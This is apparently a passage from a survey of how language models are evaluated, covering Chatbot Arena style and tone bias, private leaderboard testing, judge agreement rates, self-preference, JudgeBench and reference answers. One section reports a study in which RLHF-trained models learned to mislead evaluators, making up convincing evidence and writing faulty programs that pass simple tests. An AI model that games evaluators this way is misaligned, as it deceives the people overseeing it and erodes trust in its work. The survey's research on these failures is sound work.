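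The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the style that had the most. They were supposed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned only £0.60 per pair of answers, so they had little reason to spend long on it. The cautious answers were often shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own error rates are rough, because the 300 answers covered five styles and the researchers knew what they were testing, but the gap between 2% and 25% is too large to be explained by these limitations.

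Annotators also gave assertive answers higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), so training on their preferences could make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found some sign of this in Llama 2, which was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. This evidence is weak, since the models differ in many ways and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

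### Style and strategy on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's own team has shown that style affects votes. In 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, adjusted the ranking for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, much as Dubois and colleagues had adjusted AlpacaEval for length. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts.

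Arena later found that tone also matters, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for style can go too far, because a longer answer may win by explaining its reasoning better. The team acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of better explanation with its data.

Human voters can show the same position bias as model judges. In 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects its ranking for both biases.

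*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises Chatbot Arena for letting companies test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. Taking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With a margin of error of ±10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would score about 10 points too high on average.

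The size of this effect is disputed. The researchers' simulation showed gains of over 100 points, but Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Arena's figure seems more realistic for versions of similar quality. An 11-point gain would raise the predicted win rate between two equal models from 50% to only 51.6%, though it could still change the order of models with nearly equal scores.

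A company can also tailor a model to the voters. Meta entered Arena's ranking with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The version's rank fell when Arena adjusted for style and tone.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the result is weak evidence about the leaderboard because Arena-Hard uses a model judge and no human votes. The objection is fair, but the result still suggests that developers can use data from human voters to raise the scores a model judge gives their models. Some of the gain may be real improvement on the kinds of prompts Arena users write.

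Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They asked Arena to ban companies from withdrawing scores and to limit private testing. Under Arena's April policy (Arena, 2026), companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release, and it publishes a list of retired models.

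### When people can't tell that an answer is wrong

Voters with real preferences and no bias toward style can still choose a wrong answer because they can't see the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes such errors harder to spot. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choice. They did this once with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and once with one based on people's assessments of similar arguments.

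They also trained a small DeepSeek model to write programs. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

People then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

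| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, assessments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct answers. The question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and its made-up evidence became more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's faulty program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The evaluators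 spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't trying less hard.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators could not read them in full within the time limit. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people lack the time to check an answer, and doesn't show that they would approve the same errors after careful reading. But Wen and colleagues point out that anonymous voters on public sites may spend only about a minute per comparison.

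A reward model trained on Arena votes is itself a kind of judge, and the model trained with it scored well without becoming more correct. A judge that can read the whole passage or run the full set of tests might avoid this problem, though the researchers did not test one. Such a judge would have a low agreement rate with the human evaluators. After the model was trained with the Arena-based reward, the evaluators were wrong on 48.2% of its answers, so a judge that was always right would have agreed with them only 51.8% of the time.

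### Taste, expertise and correctness

Defenders of human preference reply that style is part of what people want. A chapter in a Manning textbook on human feedback attributes Llama 3's high place on Chatbot Arena to its more entertaining personality and counts this as real value to users. The argument seems right for a travel blog or a joke, because readers are the best judges of whether they enjoyed it. It is less convincing for medical advice. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to give answers that comfort patients in the moment rather than help them over time.

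Another reply is that the human standard can be improved. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators and carefully combining several people's labels. The experiment by Wen and colleagues partly supports this, because the hurried evaluators' mistakes were identified by comparison with correct answers that groups of three to five people had established without a time limit.

But careful labels may not be enough for training. People with no time limit made the assessments behind the second reward model, and training on it still made wrong answers much more convincing. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) points out that experts also disagree with each other, and recommends clear guidelines and written reasons for each ranking. Even the lawyers in the study by Yang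 and colleagues seem to have been influenced by length.

Developers can also score correctness separately from preference. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring qualities such as accuracy separately made the model judges significantly better at assessing accuracy, but it did not significantly help the crowd workers. Model judges can therefore avoid the human tendency to favor style over accuracy if they are asked about accuracy separately. They often share that tendency when asked for an overall preference. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that they put style above factuality and safety.

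Arena now uses automated scoring both to replace votes and to supplement them. On July 30, 2026, it launched AutoEval, in which a reward model trained on millions of votes scores a new model in place of voters (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). Because this judge learns to predict votes, it will probably also learn voters' tendency to prefer confident errors. Two weeks earlier, Arena had introduced a ranking that combines votes with a check of factual claims, because voters rarely have time to check them. Visitors see that ranking only if they turn it on.

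## What a high agreement rate does and does not show

Developers who treat human votes as the standard often defend a judge by citing a single agreement rate, such as the 85% that Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench. That rate depends heavily on which comparisons it includes. It also doesn't show whether the judge's errors favour some models over others, which matters more for a ranking than their number.

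### Ties and easy pairs

Agreement between GPT-4 and the annotator falls from 85% to 66% when ties and inconsistent verdicts are included. These percentages imply that the two agreed on only about a third of the 484 comparisons excluded from the higher figure. When one called a tie, the other usually picked a winner.

Leaving out ties can hide large differences between judges. GPT-4 assessed the MT-Bench answers both by comparing them in pairs and by scoring them one at a time. The two sets of verdicts agreed 97% of the time without ties, but only 70% with them. Leaving out ties is reasonable if the question is whether the judge can recognise a clear winner, but a developer comparing two similar models will see many close calls.

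Lopsided pairs also raise the agreement rate, because GPT-4 and people agreed far more often when one model was clearly better. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of close pairs and 98% of lopsided ones. The same judge would score 84% on a test with equal numbers of both and about 92% on a test with four lopsided pairs for every close one.

A judge can also have a high agreement rate while missing most cases of the rarer label when one label is much more common than the other. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) had three recent models check a grammar benchmark. Each item has two sentences, one of which is meant to be acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English items, and on 19 items no more than half of them chose the intended sentence. When asked to choose a sentence, the models agreed with the majority on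 94% to 95% of items, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the 19 items, while a single person caught 47%. A program that always chose the intended sentence would have agreed with the majority on about 95% of items and caught none of the 19.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Averaging over many prompts removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to a third model's 58% of the time, and model B's 60% of the time. If the judge overrates A by 3 points and underrates B by 1, the win rates it reports will approach 61% for A and 59% for B, which ranks them in the wrong order.

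A systematic error changes the ranking of models only if it affects some models more than others. In the grammar study, ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on the items that the main model validator wrongly flagged than on the items it accepted. Removing everything it flagged therefore raised the models' scores by 5.6 points on average, but at most 2 of the 45 pairs of models swapped places.

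Dorner and colleagues define judge bias as the average score a judge gives a model minus the model's true average score. The agreement rate gives the total number of errors, while the bias depends on how many raise the score and how many lower it. Two judges could each agree with people on 85 answers in 100 but have different biases. One that accepts 8 bad answers and rejects 7 good ones overrates the model by 1 point, while one that accepts 15 bad answers and rejects no good ones overrates it by 15 points.

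If a judge agrees with humans at a rate of r, its score for a model can be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction, as long as the model gives enough bad answers for the judge to accept or good ones for it to reject. At 85% agreement, one model could score 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, so only models more than 30 points apart are guaranteed to be ranked correctly. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and guaranteeing their order would require an agreement rate above 99% on every model.

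Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can completely reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. Against the judge's key, A scores 95 and B scores 85, because a model matches the key on the other 20 questions only when it is wrong.

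| | True score | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 5 | 15 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 15 | 5 | 85 |

A model loses a point for each additional question it gets right, because it differs from the judge on that question. The judge's marks are still correct 80% of the time for both models.

On MMLU, researchers used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, to grade Claude Sonnet and hypothetical improved versions of it, made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. The resulting ranking was badly distorted. They also used Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, to grade ten leading models of 2024. The resulting order was far from correct, though not fully reversed.

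These proofs describe worst cases. A gap of almost 30 points can disappear only if the judge's errors on one model all raise its score and its errors on the other all lower its score. The reversal requires better models to get right everything the judge gets right, which is only roughly true of real models. It also applies to a judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own, and judging an answer can be easier than producing one.

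A judge with a high agreement rate can still give scores that differ from people's. *Judging the Judges* (2025) found that even the best judges' scores differed from people's by up to 5 points in a simple exam setting, and some judges with high agreement were much further off. Smaller judges, and even a plain text-matching metric, still gave a reasonable indication of how the models being tested ranked.

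### How well judges rank models

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how well judges rank models. It collected answers from 63 models to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and compared each judge's ranking of the models with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. There were 48 judges: eight reward models, and ten language models that each judged in four ways. The four ways were giving a score from 0 to 100, choosing a label from "very bad" to "very good", saying whether the response was good, and comparing it with a response from GPT-4.

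The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure the match, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.83, which means it put about 92% of pairs in the right order. The tenth best judge reached 0.78. These figures are slightly generous because each is the judge's best result across several ways of judging and combining scores. The 63 models being ranked also covered a wide range of ability.

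Gera and colleagues found that the judges that were best at picking the better of two responses were not always the best at ranking models. A judge can be accurate overall but still rank one model wrongly if many of its errors concern that model. The way they asked for a judgment mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. Most judges ranked models more accurately when they scored answers one at a time than when they compared answers, although GPT-4o was an exception. This goes against the common advice to use comparisons.

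A newer test is less reassuring. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent judges assess 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models, using 2025 Chatbot Arena votes in which people had picked a winner. The judges saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau | Model pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
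| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

All five judges had low agreement with individual votes, partly because they could call a tie and no voter in this sample had. Yet two ranked the models almost exactly as the voters did, so a judge with a low agreement rate can still rank models well. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67. They caution that a ranking of nine models is a coarse measure, and that Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. The two larger Claude models did worse than the small one, but this only means that their preferences were further from the voters'.

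The researchers also examined how many verdicts each judge needed. On 23 pairs of models, the winner had received at least 60% of the votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked that winner with 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while it took 50 or more human votes to do so on eight of them. A judge's verdicts can therefore be less noisy than single votes when its preferences match the voters'. But even with 100 verdicts, Opus failed to pick the voters' winner reliably on eight pairs and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge gave the voters' winner a win rate below 50% or only slightly above it.

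Developers who have no human labels sometimes check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. This can expose a bad judge. Of 23 pairs of models on which voters had a statistically significant preference, Luna reached a clear verdict on 14, and only half of those verdicts were right. When Haiku also had to agree, 7 of 8 verdicts were right, but the other 15 pairs had no result. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong, so using both gave the same results as using either alone.

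Judges can also agree with each other much more than with people. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other on 94% to 96% of decisive verdicts on Chatbot Arena, but with voters on only 83% to 87%. Han and Kim cite a 2026 analysis by Arena in which voters chose the same answer as twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from unusual votes, since only one person voted on each pair of answers, but a bias shared by the judges would produce the same pattern.

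### Order

The best-known bias of model judges used to be their sensitivity to the order of the answers, but it has nearly disappeared in recent models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They changed one feature of a prompt at a time, counted how many verdicts changed, and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. By this measure, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five newer judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older ones.

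Asking a judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, is still worthwhile when the answers are close in quality. The judges in Han and Kim's study gave the same verdict in both orders on only 79% to 89% of the Arena pairs. Some of this inconsistency is unrelated to order, because four of the five judges also changed their verdicts on some pairs when the researchers repeated the whole procedure.

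The way software reads a judge's verdict can exaggerate the effect of the order in which the answers appear. To save money, some programs use only the probability of each verdict as the judge's first token and don't let the judge write an explanation. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs of answers on which a judge did not commit to a verdict at the start. Swapping the answers changed 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, but only 47.5% of those read after the judge had finished writing.

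Order bias has also reappeared in typed decision models, a new kind of cheap judge that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The typical one costs about 37 times less than a 2026 language-model judge. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested were sensitive to order, with up to 24 extra changes per 100 verdicts. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes this bias, but not others. When the prompt included a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100, compared with only 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

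### Length, formatting and tone

Judges no longer consistently prefer longer answers. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 judges penalised it, often enough to prefer the worse answer when the better one was padded. Whether penalising padding is a mistake is debatable, since padding makes an answer worse, but it is a mistake to reject a padded answer that is still the better of the two.

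In a different paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found that the direction of length bias depends on the judge. Llama and two Gemini models clearly preferred expanded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward concise ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All of them usually preferred complete answers to truncated ones, so they did distinguish missing content from brevity. A model that writes long answers can therefore score higher or lower depending on the judge.

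Formatting had a larger effect than answer order in Soumik's tests. The style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, compared with 0.04 or less for order bias on the same scale. It mostly favoured answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose.

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses cases in which people and judges disagreed to find features that might have misled the judges. The researchers then add such a feature to answers on which people and the judge had agreed, and check whether the verdict changes. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, turning an answer into a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. Adding a focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%.

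GPT-4o is the only judge that EconoTimes names. It reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrites, though some of those reversals would be justified if the rewriting also changed the answers' content. In a separate test that changed the length of answers, it reversed 36.6%. Soumik nonetheless found GPT-4o nearly neutral about length, possibly because reversals in both directions cancelled out in his measure. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about newer judges.

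Newer judges are no better than GPT-4o at ignoring tone. Lukassen and colleagues used questions with a known better answer, then padded one of the answers or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The 2026 judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84% on average, while GPT-4o's fell from 99% to 87%. The better answers were better mainly because they were clearer, and GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the altered versions, may have removed that advantage in some of them. The judges also tended to reject a better answer when it contained an invented citation, which could be a bias or a reasonable response.

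### Preference for related models

A judge may give its own company's models high scores because those models are good. Han and Kim therefore compared each judge's scores with people's votes on the same answers. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each judge scored each company's models than the voters did.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
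| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

The Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite judges favoured their own company's models. For example, voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth. But Haiku marked down other Anthropic models, and Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's models over OpenAI's. Haiku's preferences also look much like Flash-Lite's, so Flash-Lite may favour Google's models for their style rather than because they are related to it.

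Haiku and Flash-Lite had large biases but still produced the best rankings, probably because their biases mostly matched the voters' preferences. The voters put Google and OpenAI models in the top four places and Anthropic models in the bottom three, and these two judges exaggerated the gaps between them. Judges that are more consistent than individual voters would also widen the gaps, even without bias. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. If Anthropic released a model that voters loved, both judges might well underrate it.

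Researchers can also test for self-preference without human votes. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) estimated how generously each judge scored overall and how highly judges rated each model's writing, then checked whether judges scored their own family's texts higher than these two factors predicted. They did, except for Sonnet, which scored its own family's texts lower than predicted. Judges also gave texts higher scores under a human name than under a model's name. For the judge Sol, 57% of this label bias persisted from one document to the next, compared with 62% for Argon and 19% for Sonnet. Only the rest would average out over many documents.

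Researchers do not yet agree on how large self-preference is. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models showed as much self-preference as less capable ones, and sometimes more. But Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

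### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known remedy for a judge's bias is the length-controlled win rate, the correction that Dubois and colleagues applied to AlpacaEval. Their regression has this form:

log-odds of a win = model's own strength + effect of length difference + effect of the prompt's difficulty

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of winning, so 0 means a 50% chance. Suppose a model has log-odds of 0.6 on a typical prompt, which is a win rate of 65%, and 0.4 of the 0.6 comes from writing longer answers than its opponent. Without the length effect, the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is 55%. The method needs no human labels, and it works whether the judge favors long or short answers, because the regression estimates the direction of the length effect from the judge's verdicts.

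But the length correction counts any other bias toward the model as part of the model's strength. If the remaining 0.2 came entirely from the judge's bias toward its own model family, people would rate the two models equal, but the corrected win rate would still be 55%. Bias toward lists, bold text or a professional tone also remains, except to the extent that it correlates with length. Like Arena's style adjustment, the correction can also remove too much. Even after correction, the verbose and concise versions of GPT-4 Turbo were still almost 10 points apart.

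Developers can add more features to the regression, as Li and colleagues did with formatting for Arena-Hard, but they can correct only for features they have thought to measure. *Auditing the Judge* presents a method that finds features automatically and then uses a regression to remove their effects. According to EconoTimes, this corrected only about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by the biases.

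### Checking a judge on each model

A bias toward some feature distorts a ranking only if the models differ in that feature. If two models use lists equally often, a judge's bias toward lists will rarely change which one wins. A developer can start by comparing the models' average length, formatting and tone, which takes little effort. This comparison won't reveal a bias toward a feature the developer didn't measure, or toward models related to the judge.

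To detect those biases, the developer needs a separate calibration set for each model, drawn at random from that model's answers. The judge's bias should be about the same in every set, and a single agreement rate for all models together can't show whether it is. In Fiedler's biology test, for example, the judge was nearly guessing on one model's answers and moderately good on the other's, a difference that a single rate would hide.

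Detecting a small difference between two models' biases takes many human labels. Suppose the judge and people disagree on 30% of verdicts, with roughly equal numbers of errors in each direction. With 200 labels per model, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about ±11 points. Reducing it to ±5 takes about 920 labels per model. Han and Kim had between 870 and 2,163 votes for each figure in their table of companies, but many developers have only a few dozen labels.

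*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that if a judge behaves the same way toward every model, the right ranking can be recovered with two possible scores, such as good and bad, but not always with three or more. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3, and its only error is giving a 3 to half of the answers that deserve a 2. A model whose answers all deserve a 2 gets an average of 2.5. Another model, with 40% of its answers deserving a 1 and the rest a 3, correctly gets 2.2, so the judge ranks it lower even though it is better on average. With three or more possible scores, the developer should also compare the judge's errors at each score.

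Few public datasets have human labels for each model separately. One that does comes from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore. It contains feedback that 14 models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs. All 14 models also judged the feedback, and people labelled the feedback from six of them. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that correcting the judges with human labels for five of the models reduced the largest error in a model's score to 1.2%. Those labels took about 200 hours of work, roughly 40 per model.

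## Whether agreement carries over to unfamiliar subjects, languages and models

Human labels show how well a judge does on the material they cover, but developers often use the same judge on different material, which is called distribution shift. The questions may be harder, the subject may need an expert, the text may be in another language, or the answers may come from a model that didn't exist when the developer tested the judge. Stronger judges have largely overcome the difficulty of telling right from wrong answers to hard exam questions, but they have made much less progress on missing information, and they tend to share the errors that remain.

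### Hard questions with checkable answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, wanted to test judges on answers that crowd workers could not reliably assess. They built pairs of answers from questions with known solutions:

1. They took college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems from existing tests.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers.
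3. A second model checked the marking. The researchers dropped answers on which the two disagreed, which were usually correct answers in the wrong format.
4. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.

This produced 350 pairs. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge gets little help from differences in style.

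GPT-4o chose the right answer in 50.9% of pairs with a simple prompt, and in 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which asks the judge to solve the problem first. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%. Their description of GPT-4o's results as only slightly better than random guessing is therefore a bit harsh, though GPT-4o still failed on more than 40% of the pairs. Models that reason at length before answering did better, with OpenAI's o3-mini reaching 80.9% at its highest setting.

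In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared judges from several generations on JudgeBench and on RewardBench, an older collection of mostly easier pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. They scored each pair in only one order, so guessing would score 50% and the figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Jev is one of the cheap typed decision models.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
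|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 92.8% | 74.3% |
| Jev | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |

These judges score within 4 points of each other on RewardBench but are 29 points apart on JudgeBench.

Wrong labels don't explain the gap between Jev and GPT-6. A person who could not see the labels or the verdicts checked the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. Jev was about as good as GPT-6 when the verdict was visible in the text, as with chat quality or support from a supplied passage, but worse when the judge had to work something out. On logic puzzles, Jev was right 68.4% of the time and GPT-6 95.9%.

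Most of the improvement since 2024 seems to come from reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% on JudgeBench without reasoning and 93.1% with it, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% with reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, rose from 65.6% to 84.0% with reasoning, but took about two minutes per judgment on a laptop.

A cheap judge can be useful on hard material if it passes its uncertain cases to a better one. Li and colleagues tried this on two new sets of questions where Jev alone was 14 points behind GPT-6. They used 100 labelled pairs from each set to set the confidence level below which a pair went to GPT-6. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. On RewardBench, a similar procedure sent 25% of the pairs to GPT-6.

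### Questions the judge gets wrong itself

On JudgeBench, judging an answer was mostly no easier than producing one. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly. The results varied by subject. GPT-4o was better at judging maths than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the programming problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

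*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined the same relationship in finance. Professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, for example on how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unclear. Five of the models then judged the answers.

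Without a correct reference answer, judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions it had got wrong, using its own solution as the reference, its kappa with the experts was 0.16. Giving judges an expert's reference answer recovered most of the lost agreement. With an expert's reference, even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

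A reference helps only if it is right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared several kinds:

| Reference answer | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by experts | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A checked answer from a model was therefore nearly as useful as an expert's, but a wrong one was worse than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions. Writing and checking each finance question with its reference took about an hour, though a developer can reuse the reference for every model that answers the question.

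Stronger models have made references much cheaper. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference for each JudgeBench question and gave it to 14 decision models. Without the reference, the models scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. With it, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The saving is largest when many answers share a reference. Picking the best of 16 answers cost half a cent with Jev and a GPT-5.6 reference, compared with 8.3 cents when GPT-5.6 judged every answer with reasoning. But the cheap judges rely on GPT-5.6's references, so this method won't help with questions that GPT-5.6 can't answer.

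Judges also don't always follow the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by them. This could be a problem when the right answer has changed since the judge was trained, or when a company's rules differ from the usual ones.

### Information the judge hasn't seen

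A more capable judge can work out more answers for itself, but it can't check a summary against an article it hasn't read. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant found three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer, although one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, but flagged the error once it could read the passages.

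The researchers tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had compared with source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive judge, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the documents than the cheapest did with them.

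It might seem that a reference answer could take the place of the source, since many developers already have one. Kumar and colleagues found that this depends on how many different answers are acceptable:

| What the judge saw besides the answer | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
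| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For questions with one right answer, a reference answer helped the judge even more than the source did. For summaries, a reference summary didn't help on its own, and adding it to the source article removed most of the article's benefit, probably because two good summaries can include different facts from the same article. With both, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. The summary results come from one judge and one dataset, but Subramanian's figures show something similar. On RewardBench 2, which mixes several kinds of task, adding a reference lowered the score of DReX-Max, the best of the decision models there, from 87.0% to 81.8%, although it helped most of the weaker ones.

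Missing information does more damage if a model revises its work on the judge's advice. In one experiment, models' first drafts met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. After the models revised their drafts using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the figure fell to 70%. Telling them to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. Hiding only the specific requirements from the judge did nearly as much harm as hiding the whole task, and is more likely in practice. It can happen when the requirements are in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the judge sees only the user's message.

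Judges can also be very confident without the information they need. Li and colleagues asked Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether 200 general answers contained made-up information, without giving them a source. The judges agreed with the human labels on 53.5% to 56.0% of answers, against 50% for guessing, but their average stated confidence was between 91% and 96%. The labels date from 2023, and some may be wrong. In a separate set of short answers from the same benchmark, people checked 26 cases where both Jev and GPT-6 disagreed with the label, and found that the label was wrong in 24. GPT-5.4's result is still discouraging, because it did barely better than the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

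### Expert fields

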